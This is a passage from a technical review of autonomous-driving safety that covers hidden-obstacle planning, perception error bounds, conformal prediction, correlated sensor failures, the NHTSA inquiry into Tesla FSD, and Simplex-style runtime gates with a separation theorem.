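| 180 m away, 2 m/s | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 96%, 34.6 s | 94%, 38.3 s |
| 120 m away, 6 m/s | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 90%, 29.2 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 98%, 25.3 s | 82%, 27.5 s |

The time saved is large, but the safety figures are weaker evidence. One collision in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, which would break the limit in the second row. The pedestrians in the tests also arrived at times drawn from the same distribution that Wang and colleagues used to compute Ψ, so the tests do not show what happens if pedestrians come out twice as often as the developers assumed. The planner based on reachable sets collided because its model of the car was slightly wrong, so a worst-case method can also fail when its model is wrong.

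The guarantee covers the next T seconds (10 in the experiments), and an hour contains 360 such periods. Even if ε is one in a million, a car that was always at the limit could have a collision about every 2,800 hours. The limit also applies to an average over everything the car cannot see. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a child is beyond the van, and the car is certain to hit her if she is there, Ψ is 98 per cent. That satisfies a limit of 95 per cent, so the car may drive past without slowing down.

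### A learned map of risk

The method by Wang and colleagues needs a model of when people appear. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, train a neural network to estimate risk from the road layout and the car's field of view. Recordings of real traffic contain few near-misses with hidden vehicles, so they generate them:

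1. *Add hidden vehicles.* The software takes 1,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings, and places vehicles at random in hidden stretches of lane.
2. *Make them dangerous.* A generative model produces realistic paths for these vehicles. The software steers the paths towards the car while keeping them close to the road.
3. *Score the ground.* Each half-metre square gets a risk value between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of predicted paths that pass nearby and the number of near-collisions with the car's planned path.
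4. *Train the network.* It learns to predict these values for points along the car's path. The planner then adds a penalty equal to the risk value times the square of the speed.

On 100 other scenes from the dataset, Jia and colleagues measured the time to collision, which is the time two road users would take to collide if they carried on as they were. The lowest value in each scene averaged 3.6 seconds for a planner that ignored hidden vehicles, 4.4 seconds for the method by Park and colleagues, which uses reachable sets, and 7.7 seconds for the risk map. The same network averaged only 4.9 seconds when trained without the generated near-misses, so most of the gain came from adding them.

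The training scenes are designed to exaggerate danger, so a risk value of 0.4 does not mean a 40 per cent chance of a collision. Jia and colleagues offer no guarantee and report neither collision rates nor travel times. Longer times to collision could partly result from slower driving. In these tests, the car followed a fixed path and the planner chose only its speed. A developer could use the map to make a car slow down earlier, but not to supply a number for a safety case.

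### Errors in what the car can see

All these methods deal with hidden ground, and worst-case planners often assume that the car detects everything in its line of sight. Real perception software also makes mistakes there, for instance by placing the vehicle ahead 30 metres away when it is 26 metres away. A *perception contract* limits such errors. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of outputs that the perception software may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions:

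- *Conformance:* in every state and every kind of weather that the contract covers, the software's actual output lies in M(x).
- *Correctness:* whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, it keeps the car within a set of safe states from which it can continue safely.

Engineers can prove correctness from a model of the car and its controller, but they can only test conformance because nobody has a formula for how a neural network responds to every foggy street.

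While driving, the car must infer the true state from the output, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. For an output y, the preimage M⁻¹(y) is the set of all true states that could have produced it, which is an information set for a single reading. If the contract allows distance errors of up to 10 per cent of the true distance, an output of 30 metres means that the vehicle ahead is between 27.3 and 33.3 metres away. The software then passes the riskiest state in the set, here 27.3 metres, to the controller as if it were the true state.

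Acting on the riskiest state works only if the same action is also safe in all the less risky ones. This is usually true for the distance to the vehicle ahead. It is false in the earlier scene with a possible child in front and a possible motorcyclist behind, because braking for the child endangers the rider. It can also be false for lane keeping. Miao and colleagues illustrate risk by the distance from the centre of the lane, so a car near the left edge is as risky as one near the right edge, although they need opposite steering. If the car could be in either position, the riskiest state does not determine which way to steer.

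They tested the correction in CARLA on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect information, the car completed all of them safely. With its real perception software, it completed 9, all in clear weather. With the correction, it also completed 33 of the other 45, and these took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect information.

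Miao and colleagues trace all 12 remaining failures to a lack of conformance, where the true state lay outside the predicted preimage. They did not prove the preimages correct, but predicted them with a network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states. On new data, the predicted set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. The controller may also matter, since 9 of the failures occurred with one steering method and none with another in the same weather.

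When the errors are too large, developers need to find out where. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for a controller together with a proof that it works for every state in the estimated set. The search can fail if very different true states produce the same perception output. It then lists the outputs responsible, so developers can see what the perception software has to learn to distinguish.

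### Conformal prediction

A developer can also choose in advance how often the set should contain the true state. Conformal prediction turns a network's single best guess into a set with a stated *coverage*, which is the probability that the set includes the truth. It needs *calibration data*, meaning examples with known answers that the network did not see in training. With 99 calibration images and a desired coverage of 95 per cent, one standard version works as follows:

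1. *Score the errors.* For each image, take one minus the probability that the network gave to the true state. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. *Find the threshold.* Sort the scores and take the 95th from the bottom. Say it is 0.93.
3. *Build the set.* For a new image, include every state whose score would be at most 0.93, which means every state to which the network gives at least 7 per cent.

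If the network assigns a new image probabilities of 60 per cent for "centre", 25 for "left", 10 for "far left" and 5 for "right", the set contains the first three. The method works because the new image's score, when ranked with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds for any network, but the new image must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that the images were equally likely to arise in any order.

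Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use these sets in a runtime gate. They first work out which actions are safe in each state, as if perception were perfect. An action counts as safe if some choice of later actions keeps the probability of failure within five steps at or below a limit λ. The gate admits only actions that are safe in every state of the predicted set. This is the common safe action again, but the set of states comes from calibration data rather than from a model of everything possible.

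Scarbro and colleagues' test task was to keep an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot in a simulator took the aeroplane's place. They divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states, and it could go left, right or straight on. A run failed if the robot left the taxiway or turned too far. The robot was *stuck* if no action was safe in every state of the predicted set. They used a program to calculate the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck from a model, for up to 30 steps.

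With 95 per cent coverage, the robot succeeded more often than with a gate that used only the network's best guess. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, failures became rarer still, but the robot got stuck so often that it succeeded less often than with the simpler gate. Higher coverage requires larger sets of possible states, and the states in a larger set have fewer safe actions in common. The simpler gate never got stuck, because each state on its own had at least one safe action.

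### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, but only if perception is perfect and the robot never gets stuck without a safe action. With their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, the limit for 30 steps is 96 per cent, which is almost no guarantee. A limit of 1 per cent would require λ to be about 0.0003. Assuming that the robot never gets stuck also removes the difficult part of the problem, because the robot runs out of safe actions when it has to allow for more possible states. They suggest that a stuck robot could halt, take another reading or call a human operator, but do not model this.

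The paper leaves the proof for imperfect perception to future work because it calibrates the network with images from random positions on the taxiway. Once the gate is choosing actions, the robot visits some positions more than others, so its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. The paper proposes collecting new images with the gate switched on, recalibrating, and repeating this, but does not yet investigate whether the process converges.

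Coverage is also an average over all scenes. Suppose that 2 per cent of a car's driving is in fog at night, and the sets contain the true state 46 per cent of the time there and 96 per cent of the time elsewhere. The overall coverage is 95 per cent, as promised, although in fog at night the sets are wrong more often than right. Developers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough foggy examples, but they usually don't have enough examples of rare scenes. Even for common scenes, this standard method needs about a million calibration examples to limit misses to one in a million.

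If a company calibrates in Phoenix and deploys in a city with snow and many more cyclists, the new scenes are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies. Recalibrating with local data restores the 95 per cent average without retraining the network, but somebody has to collect and label that data before the cars rely on it.

Even when coverage is valid, it applies only to single readings. At ten readings per second, 95 per cent coverage allows, on average, one set every two seconds that omits the true state. Many of these errors do no harm, because the omitted state calls for the same action as the states in the set or the next reading corrects the mistake. But if one cause, such as glare, spoils many readings in a row, the car may act on wrong sets for the whole time it needs to stop.

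### What each kind of claim supports in a safety case

For the parked vans, a worst-case claim could be that the car never hits a child who steps out at up to 2 m/s, as long as it detects her at once and has the assumed grip. A probabilistic claim could be that the car hits a child at fewer than one in a million of the vans it passes. The worst-case claim applies to every encounter within its limits, and an assessor can check the reasoning without knowing how many children there are, but it doesn't cover a child who runs out at 3 m/s. The probabilistic claim includes her, but it could be true for a city as a whole and false outside a school, where children step out far more often.

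A safety case can use both. If the worst-case argument is correct, a collision requires at least one broken assumption, so the probability of a collision is at most the probability that some assumption fails. In the earlier invented example, a child stepped out during the car's last second of approach at about one van in 1,500. If one such child in 500 runs faster than the assumed maximum of 2 m/s, this assumption fails at about one van in 750,000. A car that passes 50 vans a day would meet such a child about once in 41 years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars about once every two weeks. Not all of these encounters would end in a collision, since the car may be far enough away to stop.

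Direct evidence for the probabilistic claim takes longer to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars hit someone at fewer than one van in a million, they must pass about three million vans without hitting anyone. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need 60 days to do this, and the result might no longer apply after a software update that changes how the cars drive past vans.

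## What several sensors add, and when they fail together

A company could use far less driving to support a claim about rare collisions if each of its cars had two sensing systems that almost never failed together. Most developers fit several sensors anyway, and get two benefits that they have to argue for separately in a safety case.

A different kind of sensor can distinguish situations that the first sensor cannot. On an unlit road, a camera may record the same black picture whether or not a pedestrian is there, but a lidar supplies its own light and gets returns from the pedestrian. A second camera next to the first would record another black picture. It mainly guards against faults, because one camera still works if the other breaks.

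Let B₁ be one sensor's information set, meaning the states that fit its readings, and let B₂ be the other's. If both sensors work as the model assumes, the true state is in B₁ ∩ B₂, so the car needs an action that is safe throughout this smaller set. If one of them may be faulty, its set may leave out the true state, so the car needs an action that is safe throughout the union B₁ ∪ B₂.

A car cannot get both benefits in full at the same moment. If fog blinds the camera and the car relies on radar to rule out a stopped vehicle, nothing protects it against a fault in the radar. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls this "incomplete" redundancy, a term from Cassel and colleagues, in which each sensor preserves a different part of the information the car needs. The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of safety, and the paper recommends looking at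 which abilities and failure conditions they cover.

### What each sensor measures

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, review how cameras, lidar and radar go wrong. "Exteroceptive" sensors measure the car's surroundings rather than the car itself. The table is based on their review.

| Sensor | What it measures | What blinds or misleads it |
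|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness in fine detail, with distance only as an estimate from geometry | Poor light, glare, low sun, fog, raindrops or condensation on the lens |
| Lidar | The position of each point that reflects its laser light | Fog, rain, snow, dirt or ice on its window, very absorbent surfaces, other lidars |
| Radar | The distance, direction and relative speed of whatever reflects its radio waves | Dirt or water on its cover, echoes that bounce off other surfaces, other radars |

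Radar is the sensor least affected by darkness and bad weather, but it captures less detail. On the research car whose recordings Possenti and colleagues use, the radar has an angular resolution of 0.9 degrees, and the lidar has a horizontal resolution of 0.2 degrees. At 50 metres, those angles span 79 and 17 centimetres. The radar may therefore merge a pedestrian with the van beside her, while the lidar can separate the two.

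None of this helps much with the child beyond the van. The van's body blocks visible light, laser pulses and nearly all radar waves, and all the car's sensors are in almost the same place. Small differences in position do matter for some occlusions. In the earlier example of a car 10 metres behind a truck, a sensor in the middle of the car could see 28 metres up the oncoming lane, while a camera 80 centimetres nearer the centre line would see 60 metres.

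A camera on a lamp post across the street, or a car coming the other way, may have a clear view of the child. Messages from another vehicle prevented the collisions in Zhang's simulated left turns. Such messages arrive late, though, so the planner has to expand the reported position into a reachable set, which covers everywhere the child could have moved since. Many streets will have no such camera or oncoming car, so the self-driving car still needs a speed that is safe without messages.

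### The joint miss rate of two channels

A *channel* is a sensor, or a group of sensors, with its own perception software. Let X₁ be 1 if channel 1 misses a pedestrian and 0 if it detects her, and define X₂ in the same way for channel 2. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, these are also the averages of X₁ and X₂, and the standard deviations are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Both channels miss her exactly when X₁X₂ = 1. The correlation of their errors is by definition

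r = (E[X₁X₂] − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose both miss rates are 0.001. If the errors are independent, r is zero and both channels miss one pedestrian in a million. If r is 0.1, they both miss about one in ten thousand, a hundred times as many. When one channel misses a pedestrian, the other also misses them about 10 per cent of the time. Improving the channels also helps less than it would if the errors were independent, since halving both miss rates only halves the joint rate instead of cutting it to a quarter.

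A rare shared cause is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. If thick fog makes both channels miss in one encounter out of 10,000, and each channel also misses nine in 10,000 from independent causes, the miss rates are still 0.001 and r is about 0.1. The fog is a *common-cause failure*, meaning one event or flaw that makes several supposedly separate components fail together. It accounts for only a tenth of each channel's misses, but for nearly all of the joint ones.

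### Fewer misses, more false braking

The joint miss rate matters if the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian. Under this rule, the car also brakes for every false detection by either channel. Suppose each channel falsely reports a pedestrian at one empty spot in 1,000, again with a correlation of 0.1. The car then brakes unnecessarily at about one empty spot in 530.

Requiring both channels to agree before the car brakes cuts false braking to about one empty spot in 10,000, but the car then fails to brake for any pedestrian whom either channel misses, or about one in 530. With three independent channels, a developer can have the car brake when at least two detect a pedestrian. If each channel has a miss rate of 0.001, the car misses about three pedestrians in a million. If a flaw affects two of the three channels, those two can still outvote the one that is right.

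Weast regards missed objects as the main safety concern, because unnecessary braking is merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. This view gets some support from a decision by the US regulator NHTSA, which closed its evaluation of unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). But unnecessary braking would still endanger the motorcyclist from the earlier example.

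Real pedestrians are also rare. If one child steps out per 1,500 vans, the invented figure used earlier, a car that accepts either channel's report would brake unnecessarily about three times for each real child. A planner can reduce unnecessary hard braking by easing off when only one channel reports somebody and braking hard only when both do, but this leaves the car less distance to stop when the single report is correct.

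### Validating each channel separately

Mobileye, the company behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, builds one channel from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar. Weast, writing for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, explains that the usual design combines all the sensors into one picture of the road and may not cope if mud covers the front camera. If each channel can drive the car safely by itself, one can take over when the other fails.

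Weast also claims that using two channels greatly reduces the testing needed. He puts the human rate at one injury crash in about 50,000 hours of driving, and wants a car whose sensing fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. He counts a failure as dangerous only if it would make the car break its safety model. If the two channels fail independently, each can fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, because the chance that both fail in a given hour is then one in 100 million.

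With no failures at all, showing 10,000 hours per channel with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that in five months at two hours a day each. A single system would need 300 million hours to support the figure of one in 100 million, or about 340 years of non-stop driving by the same fleet. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figures give 2,000.)

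The benefit shrinks quickly if the failures are correlated. At a correlation of r = 0.1, two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together about once in 100,000 hours. That is twice as good as Weast's human driver, compared with 2,000 times as good if the failures were independent. To keep the joint failure rate within twice Weast's figure for independent failures, r can be at most about 0.0001.

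Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate the same effect for labelled test images. They want to show that perception software causes far fewer deaths than drivers did in Germany in 2019 (4 per billion kilometres). In their most favourable scenario, testing one system directly takes 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Two independent systems need 52 million images. With a correlation of r = 0.01, which they describe as rare in nature, the number rises to 37 billion.

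Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing r is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is because, once the miss rates are known, measuring r is in effect the same as measuring the joint miss rate. A smaller test can still expose a large r. With miss rates of 0.001, about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss are enough to rule out a joint miss rate above one in 10,000.

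The argument for independence therefore has to come mostly from the design, for example from separate power supplies, separate software and training data collected by different people. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that using sensors based on different physical principles reduces the influences they share but cannot eliminate them. A statistical model can account for the shared influences that remain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes two models from work by Berk and colleagues: a binomial model, which treats sensor errors as independent, and a beta-binomial model, which accounts for their dependence by letting the miss probability vary. A difficult scene can then raise that probability for every sensor at once.

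### How often errors coincide

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between neural networks, in an early experiment with small pictures rather than road scenes. They trained pairs of networks to recognize either handwritten letters or ten classes of animals and machines. They varied whether the networks in a pair had the same training data, the same architecture, and the same method of setting initial weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

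When the networks shared training data, the correlation of their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for the animals and machines. With separate data, it was 0.57 to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 to 0.66 for the animals and machines. Different architectures and initial weights made almost no difference. The errors coincided most on pictures where the networks were most confident, with correlations close to 1. This is a problem for a car that uses disagreement between networks as a warning sign, though some of the shared "errors" could be wrong labels.

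They then tried to remove the correlation by penalizing a network during training for making the same mistake as its partner. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91 per cent to about 72. A mild penalty worked better, leaving the correlation at about 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Different views of the same object helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. At least one of the five networks was right on 97 per cent of the digits, at least three on 82 per cent, and all five on 39 per cent. (Angles stood in for different sensors here, so the experiment says little about a camera and a lidar.)

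In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving data. They noted which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table gives their percentages, and the correlations in the last column follow from these and the formula above.

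| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 0.51 |
| Pedestrians, any distance | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 0.31 |
| All objects | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 0.40 |

The sensors complement each other. Nearly 14 per cent of the pedestrians were found only by the camera detector, and almost 21 per cent only by the lidar detector. The camera helps most with small objects. It was the only sensor to detect 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks.

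The errors are not independent, even at close range. Within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2 per cent of objects, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Distance is a common cause of errors because it weakens the readings of both sensors. When distant pedestrians returned few laser points, both detectors missed them 82 per cent of the time. However, *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance hurt camera detection of pedestrians more than lidar detection.

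These correlations shouldn't be used directly in a safety case. The detectors are research benchmarks, and the test included no radar. A detection also counted only if it placed the object accurately. For a pedestrian in a box 70 centimetres square, an error of 40 centimetres along one side counts as a miss, although a car would still brake for her. Nobody knows whether r would be higher or lower for channels that miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Better detectors might miss only scenes that are hard for every sensor, which could raise r, or only oddities peculiar to one sensor, which could lower it.

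Having two sensors doesn't guarantee two channels. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested networks that combine camera images with lidar points. When all the lidar points were missing, these networks detected nothing, even though the cameras still worked. When each object had a 50 per cent chance of losing its lidar points, performance fell by about half, as it did for lidar-only networks. Developers have since designed networks to keep working when a sensor is lost, but a safety case would need to show that the network in question does.

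### Faults that leave each sensor looking healthy

Possenti and colleagues divide sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults. Synergistic faults are combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in condensation. Software that combines sensors can often cope with one blinded camera by giving it less weight. Calibration, software and synergistic faults are harder to handle because they can leave each sensor's output looking normal.

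**Calibration.** The software has to know where each sensor points. If vibration turns a lidar by one degree, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears 70 centimetres to the side, which may put her outside the car's path. The lidar itself still works, and giving its data a different weight doesn't correct the offset. Comparing its data with the camera's can reveal the error, unless both sensors sit on the same bracket and have turned together.

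**Timing and software.** Possenti and colleagues simulate camera and lidar frames that arrive 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late. At 40 km/h, a car that treats such a frame as current places a parked van 1.1 to 8.9 metres too far away. A camera whose driver software has crashed may keep sending its last good image. If that image shows an empty lane, it will pass a check of sharpness and brightness even after another vehicle has entered the lane.

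A lidar with a worn scanning mechanism may perform acceptably on a clear day. In fog, the missing points form moving blind spots that look much like ordinary changes in the scene. A monitor designed to catch one fault at a time may overlook them. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 fully covers such combinations, since the first deals with the worn part and the second with the fog.

Possenti and colleagues recommend a different check for each origin of faults. Comparing sensors with one another can expose calibration drift, checking timestamps and frame order can expose late or repeated data, and monitoring each sensor's health can expose wear and dirt. They have released 94 routines that add faults to recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The routines have four levels of severity, but nobody has calibrated these levels against real damaged sensors. Developers can therefore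 use the routines to test whether a monitor detects a fault, but not to estimate how often a car will have one.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which NHTSA classes as a driver assistance system, uses only cameras. Tesla stopped using radar for it in 2021 and turned the radar off in older cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, justified this in a post by saying that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), and that people already drive with eyes and a brain. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the post.

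The argument that extra sensors add noise has some merit. In theory, an extra sensor cannot make the best possible estimate worse, because the software could ignore it. But real software may weight a poor radar wrongly, and each added sensor brings more false alarms and more calibration and timing faults. The comparison with human drivers is a weaker argument. It shows that vision can be enough to drive as well as a person where a person can see, but people also drive too fast into fog, and developers promise to do better than people.

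Supporters of using several types of sensor reply that fog and glare blind every camera on a car at once, while radar keeps working. A camera-only car could still be safe in fog if it slowed down enough to stop within the distance its cameras can see, but it would first have to detect that this distance had shrunk.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD system detects when its cameras are impaired. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the agency opened the investigation in October 2024, after a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert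 until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated the detection software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

Nine crashes don't settle the argument over sensors, because they provide no crash rate and no comparison with cars that have radar, and a human driver was supposed to be supervising each time. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla's data leaves out some crashes. Jalopnik argues that the bad visibility would hardly have affected radar and lidar. Possenti and colleagues' review supports this for radar but not for lidar, because fog scatters laser light. The crashes suggest one use for radar even in a car that steers by cameras. If the radar detects a vehicle where the cameras show open road, no state of the road fits both readings, and the car has a reason to slow down before it knows which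 sensor is wrong.

The analysis was still open in July 2026. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site that relays a report by Electrek. One request asks for all material on an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". The article also reports that Musk once conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but thought no radar on the market was good enough. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

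## Runtime checks and fallback manoeuvres

When a car's radar detects a vehicle but its cameras show open road, the car has to slow down even if the planner keeps proposing 50 km/h. Developers can enforce this with a runtime gate, which checks each proposed action before the car carries it out. A gate could also shorten the safety case. If it keeps the car safe whatever the planner proposes, engineers don't have to prove anything about the planner, which may be a neural network that the company retrains every month.

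### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which Wan and colleagues trace to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software while a system was running. It has three parts:

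- a *high-performance controller*, which nobody has verified (here, the planner);
- a *safety controller*, which is simple enough to verify and carries out the fallback manoeuvre;
- a *monitor*, which decides which of the two controls the vehicle (here, the gate).

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a Simplex design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor has to take over while braking can still prevent a crash, and the hard part of a Simplex design is likewise deciding when to switch. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the usual rule. Engineers work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the safety controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches to that controller when the system reaches the region's boundary.

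A car travelling at 40 km/h towards a stationary obstacle needs 14.6 metres to stop, as in the earlier example. At 10 metres it has already left the recovery region, although it has not hit anything yet. If the gate makes a decision every tenth of a second, the car travels 1.1 metres between decisions, so the gate can accept another tenth of a second at 40 km/h only if the gap is at least 15.7 metres. If it accepts that action at 15 metres, the gap is 13.9 metres at the next decision. The gate can still reject the planner's proposals then, but it has no safe manoeuvre to replace them with.

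Besides checking whether the proposed action causes a collision, the gate therefore needs the set of states the car may be in, a model of where the action will take the car by the next check, and the condition of whatever the fallback uses, such as the brakes and tyre grip.

Engineers disagree about how much to prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach, which is to verify the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly before use. Its example of a safety controller is Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. The other approach accepts a backup plan from any source, checks it while the system is running and, if it fails, reverts to the last one that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues,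 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the safety controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Cars need the flexibility of the second approach because no fixed manoeuvre suits every street. The planners for hidden traffic described earlier also use it, since they keep the fallback from the previous cycle.

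### Why retries defeat a check on single actions

A planner usually proposes more than one action. The one by Nyberg and colleagues generates 128 candidate segments at a time. Wan and colleagues show that the risk for the car can exceed 5 per cent even if a developer tests each candidate separately and the test wrongly admits an unsafe action no more than 5 per cent of the time.

In this example, every available action is unsafe. The planner submits actions one at a time until the gate admits one, and the gate tests each action against a separate noisy measurement. If the errors are independent, all k tests are correct with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the gate admits an unsafe action with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The table also shows the two extremes, in which the test makes the same error on every action or never makes errors on two actions at once.

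| Actions tried | Same error on all | Independent errors | Never two errors at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The planner doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. It only has to keep trying.

These percentages apply when no safe action is available, so they are not the error rate of an ordinary drive. On a car, tests that use the same camera frame will tend to make the same errors, which moves the true figure towards the second column. But a developer who relies on this has to show how strongly the errors depend on each other, and the previous section described how much data that can take.

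### The separation theorem

To remedy this, Wan and colleagues propose changing what the gate certifies. Before it considers any proposal, the gate computes the whole set Â of actions it will accept. If the planner's proposal is in Â, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The gate now makes an error only if Â contains at least one unsafe action. Let ᾱ be an upper limit on the probability of this.

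The car can carry out an unsafe proposal only if it is in Â, so the probability that it does so is at most ᾱ, however many proposals the planner tries. This limit is the best possible. A planner with access to the true state could choose an unsafe action from Â whenever there was one, so the worst case over all planners is exactly the probability that Â contains an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues call the result a *separation theorem* because the guarantee does not depend on the planner, and the limit would still hold if a company replaced the planner during a drive.

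Over T decisions, the probability of breaking the safety requirement is at most

ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η,

where η is the probability that the design-time argument for the fallback fails. The sum grows quickly. With ten decisions a second and an ᾱ of one in a million, it reaches 3.6 per cent after an hour.

Adding up the risk is unnecessary if the gate admits only actions that are safe in every state in its estimated set of possible states, and checks this by a fixed calculation without random sampling. The whole limit is then Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the set ever leaves out the true state during the drive. Wan and colleagues conclude that the state estimate should be the only statistical part of the system. The estimate has to cover all its quantities jointly, because thirteen separate 95 per cent intervals with independent errors are all correct only 51 per cent of the time.

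The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Nothing bypasses the gate.** The planner must have no other route to the brakes and steering. A rule that waives the check when the planner reports high confidence is also a bypass, because the planner could always report high confidence. The gate may let the planner's suggestions shrink the certified set, which is harmless.
- **The fallback works.** As long as the gate has made no errors so far, the fallback must keep the car within its safety requirement whenever it takes over, except with probability η.
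- **The error limits hold for every planner.** Conformal prediction calibrated on the drives of one particular planner does not meet this condition, because a new planner may take the car to different places.
- **There is one gate.** With separate gates for braking and steering, for example, engineers would have to redo the analysis.

The theorem also has a technical measurability condition, which always holds if the number of actions is finite. The gate still has to use the fallback if no proposal is safe in every possible state, because the theorem doesn't remove the limit on telling similar situations apart.

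A poor planner then makes journeys slower rather than less safe, because the gate rejects more of its proposals. Even if a software update made the fallback a hundred times as frequent, the limit would stay the same, but only because η already has to cover a planner that triggers the fallback at the worst possible moments. The developer therefore has to show that the fallback is safe wherever a planner could trigger it. This is hard because the fallback is usually to stop, and a planner could trigger it on a level crossing or outside a fire station.

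### Is a stopped car safe?

A fallback manoeuvre normally ends in a minimal risk condition, which need not be the state with the least risk. SAE J3016, the industry's reference for driving automation terms, defines it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and disclaims any safety scope (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

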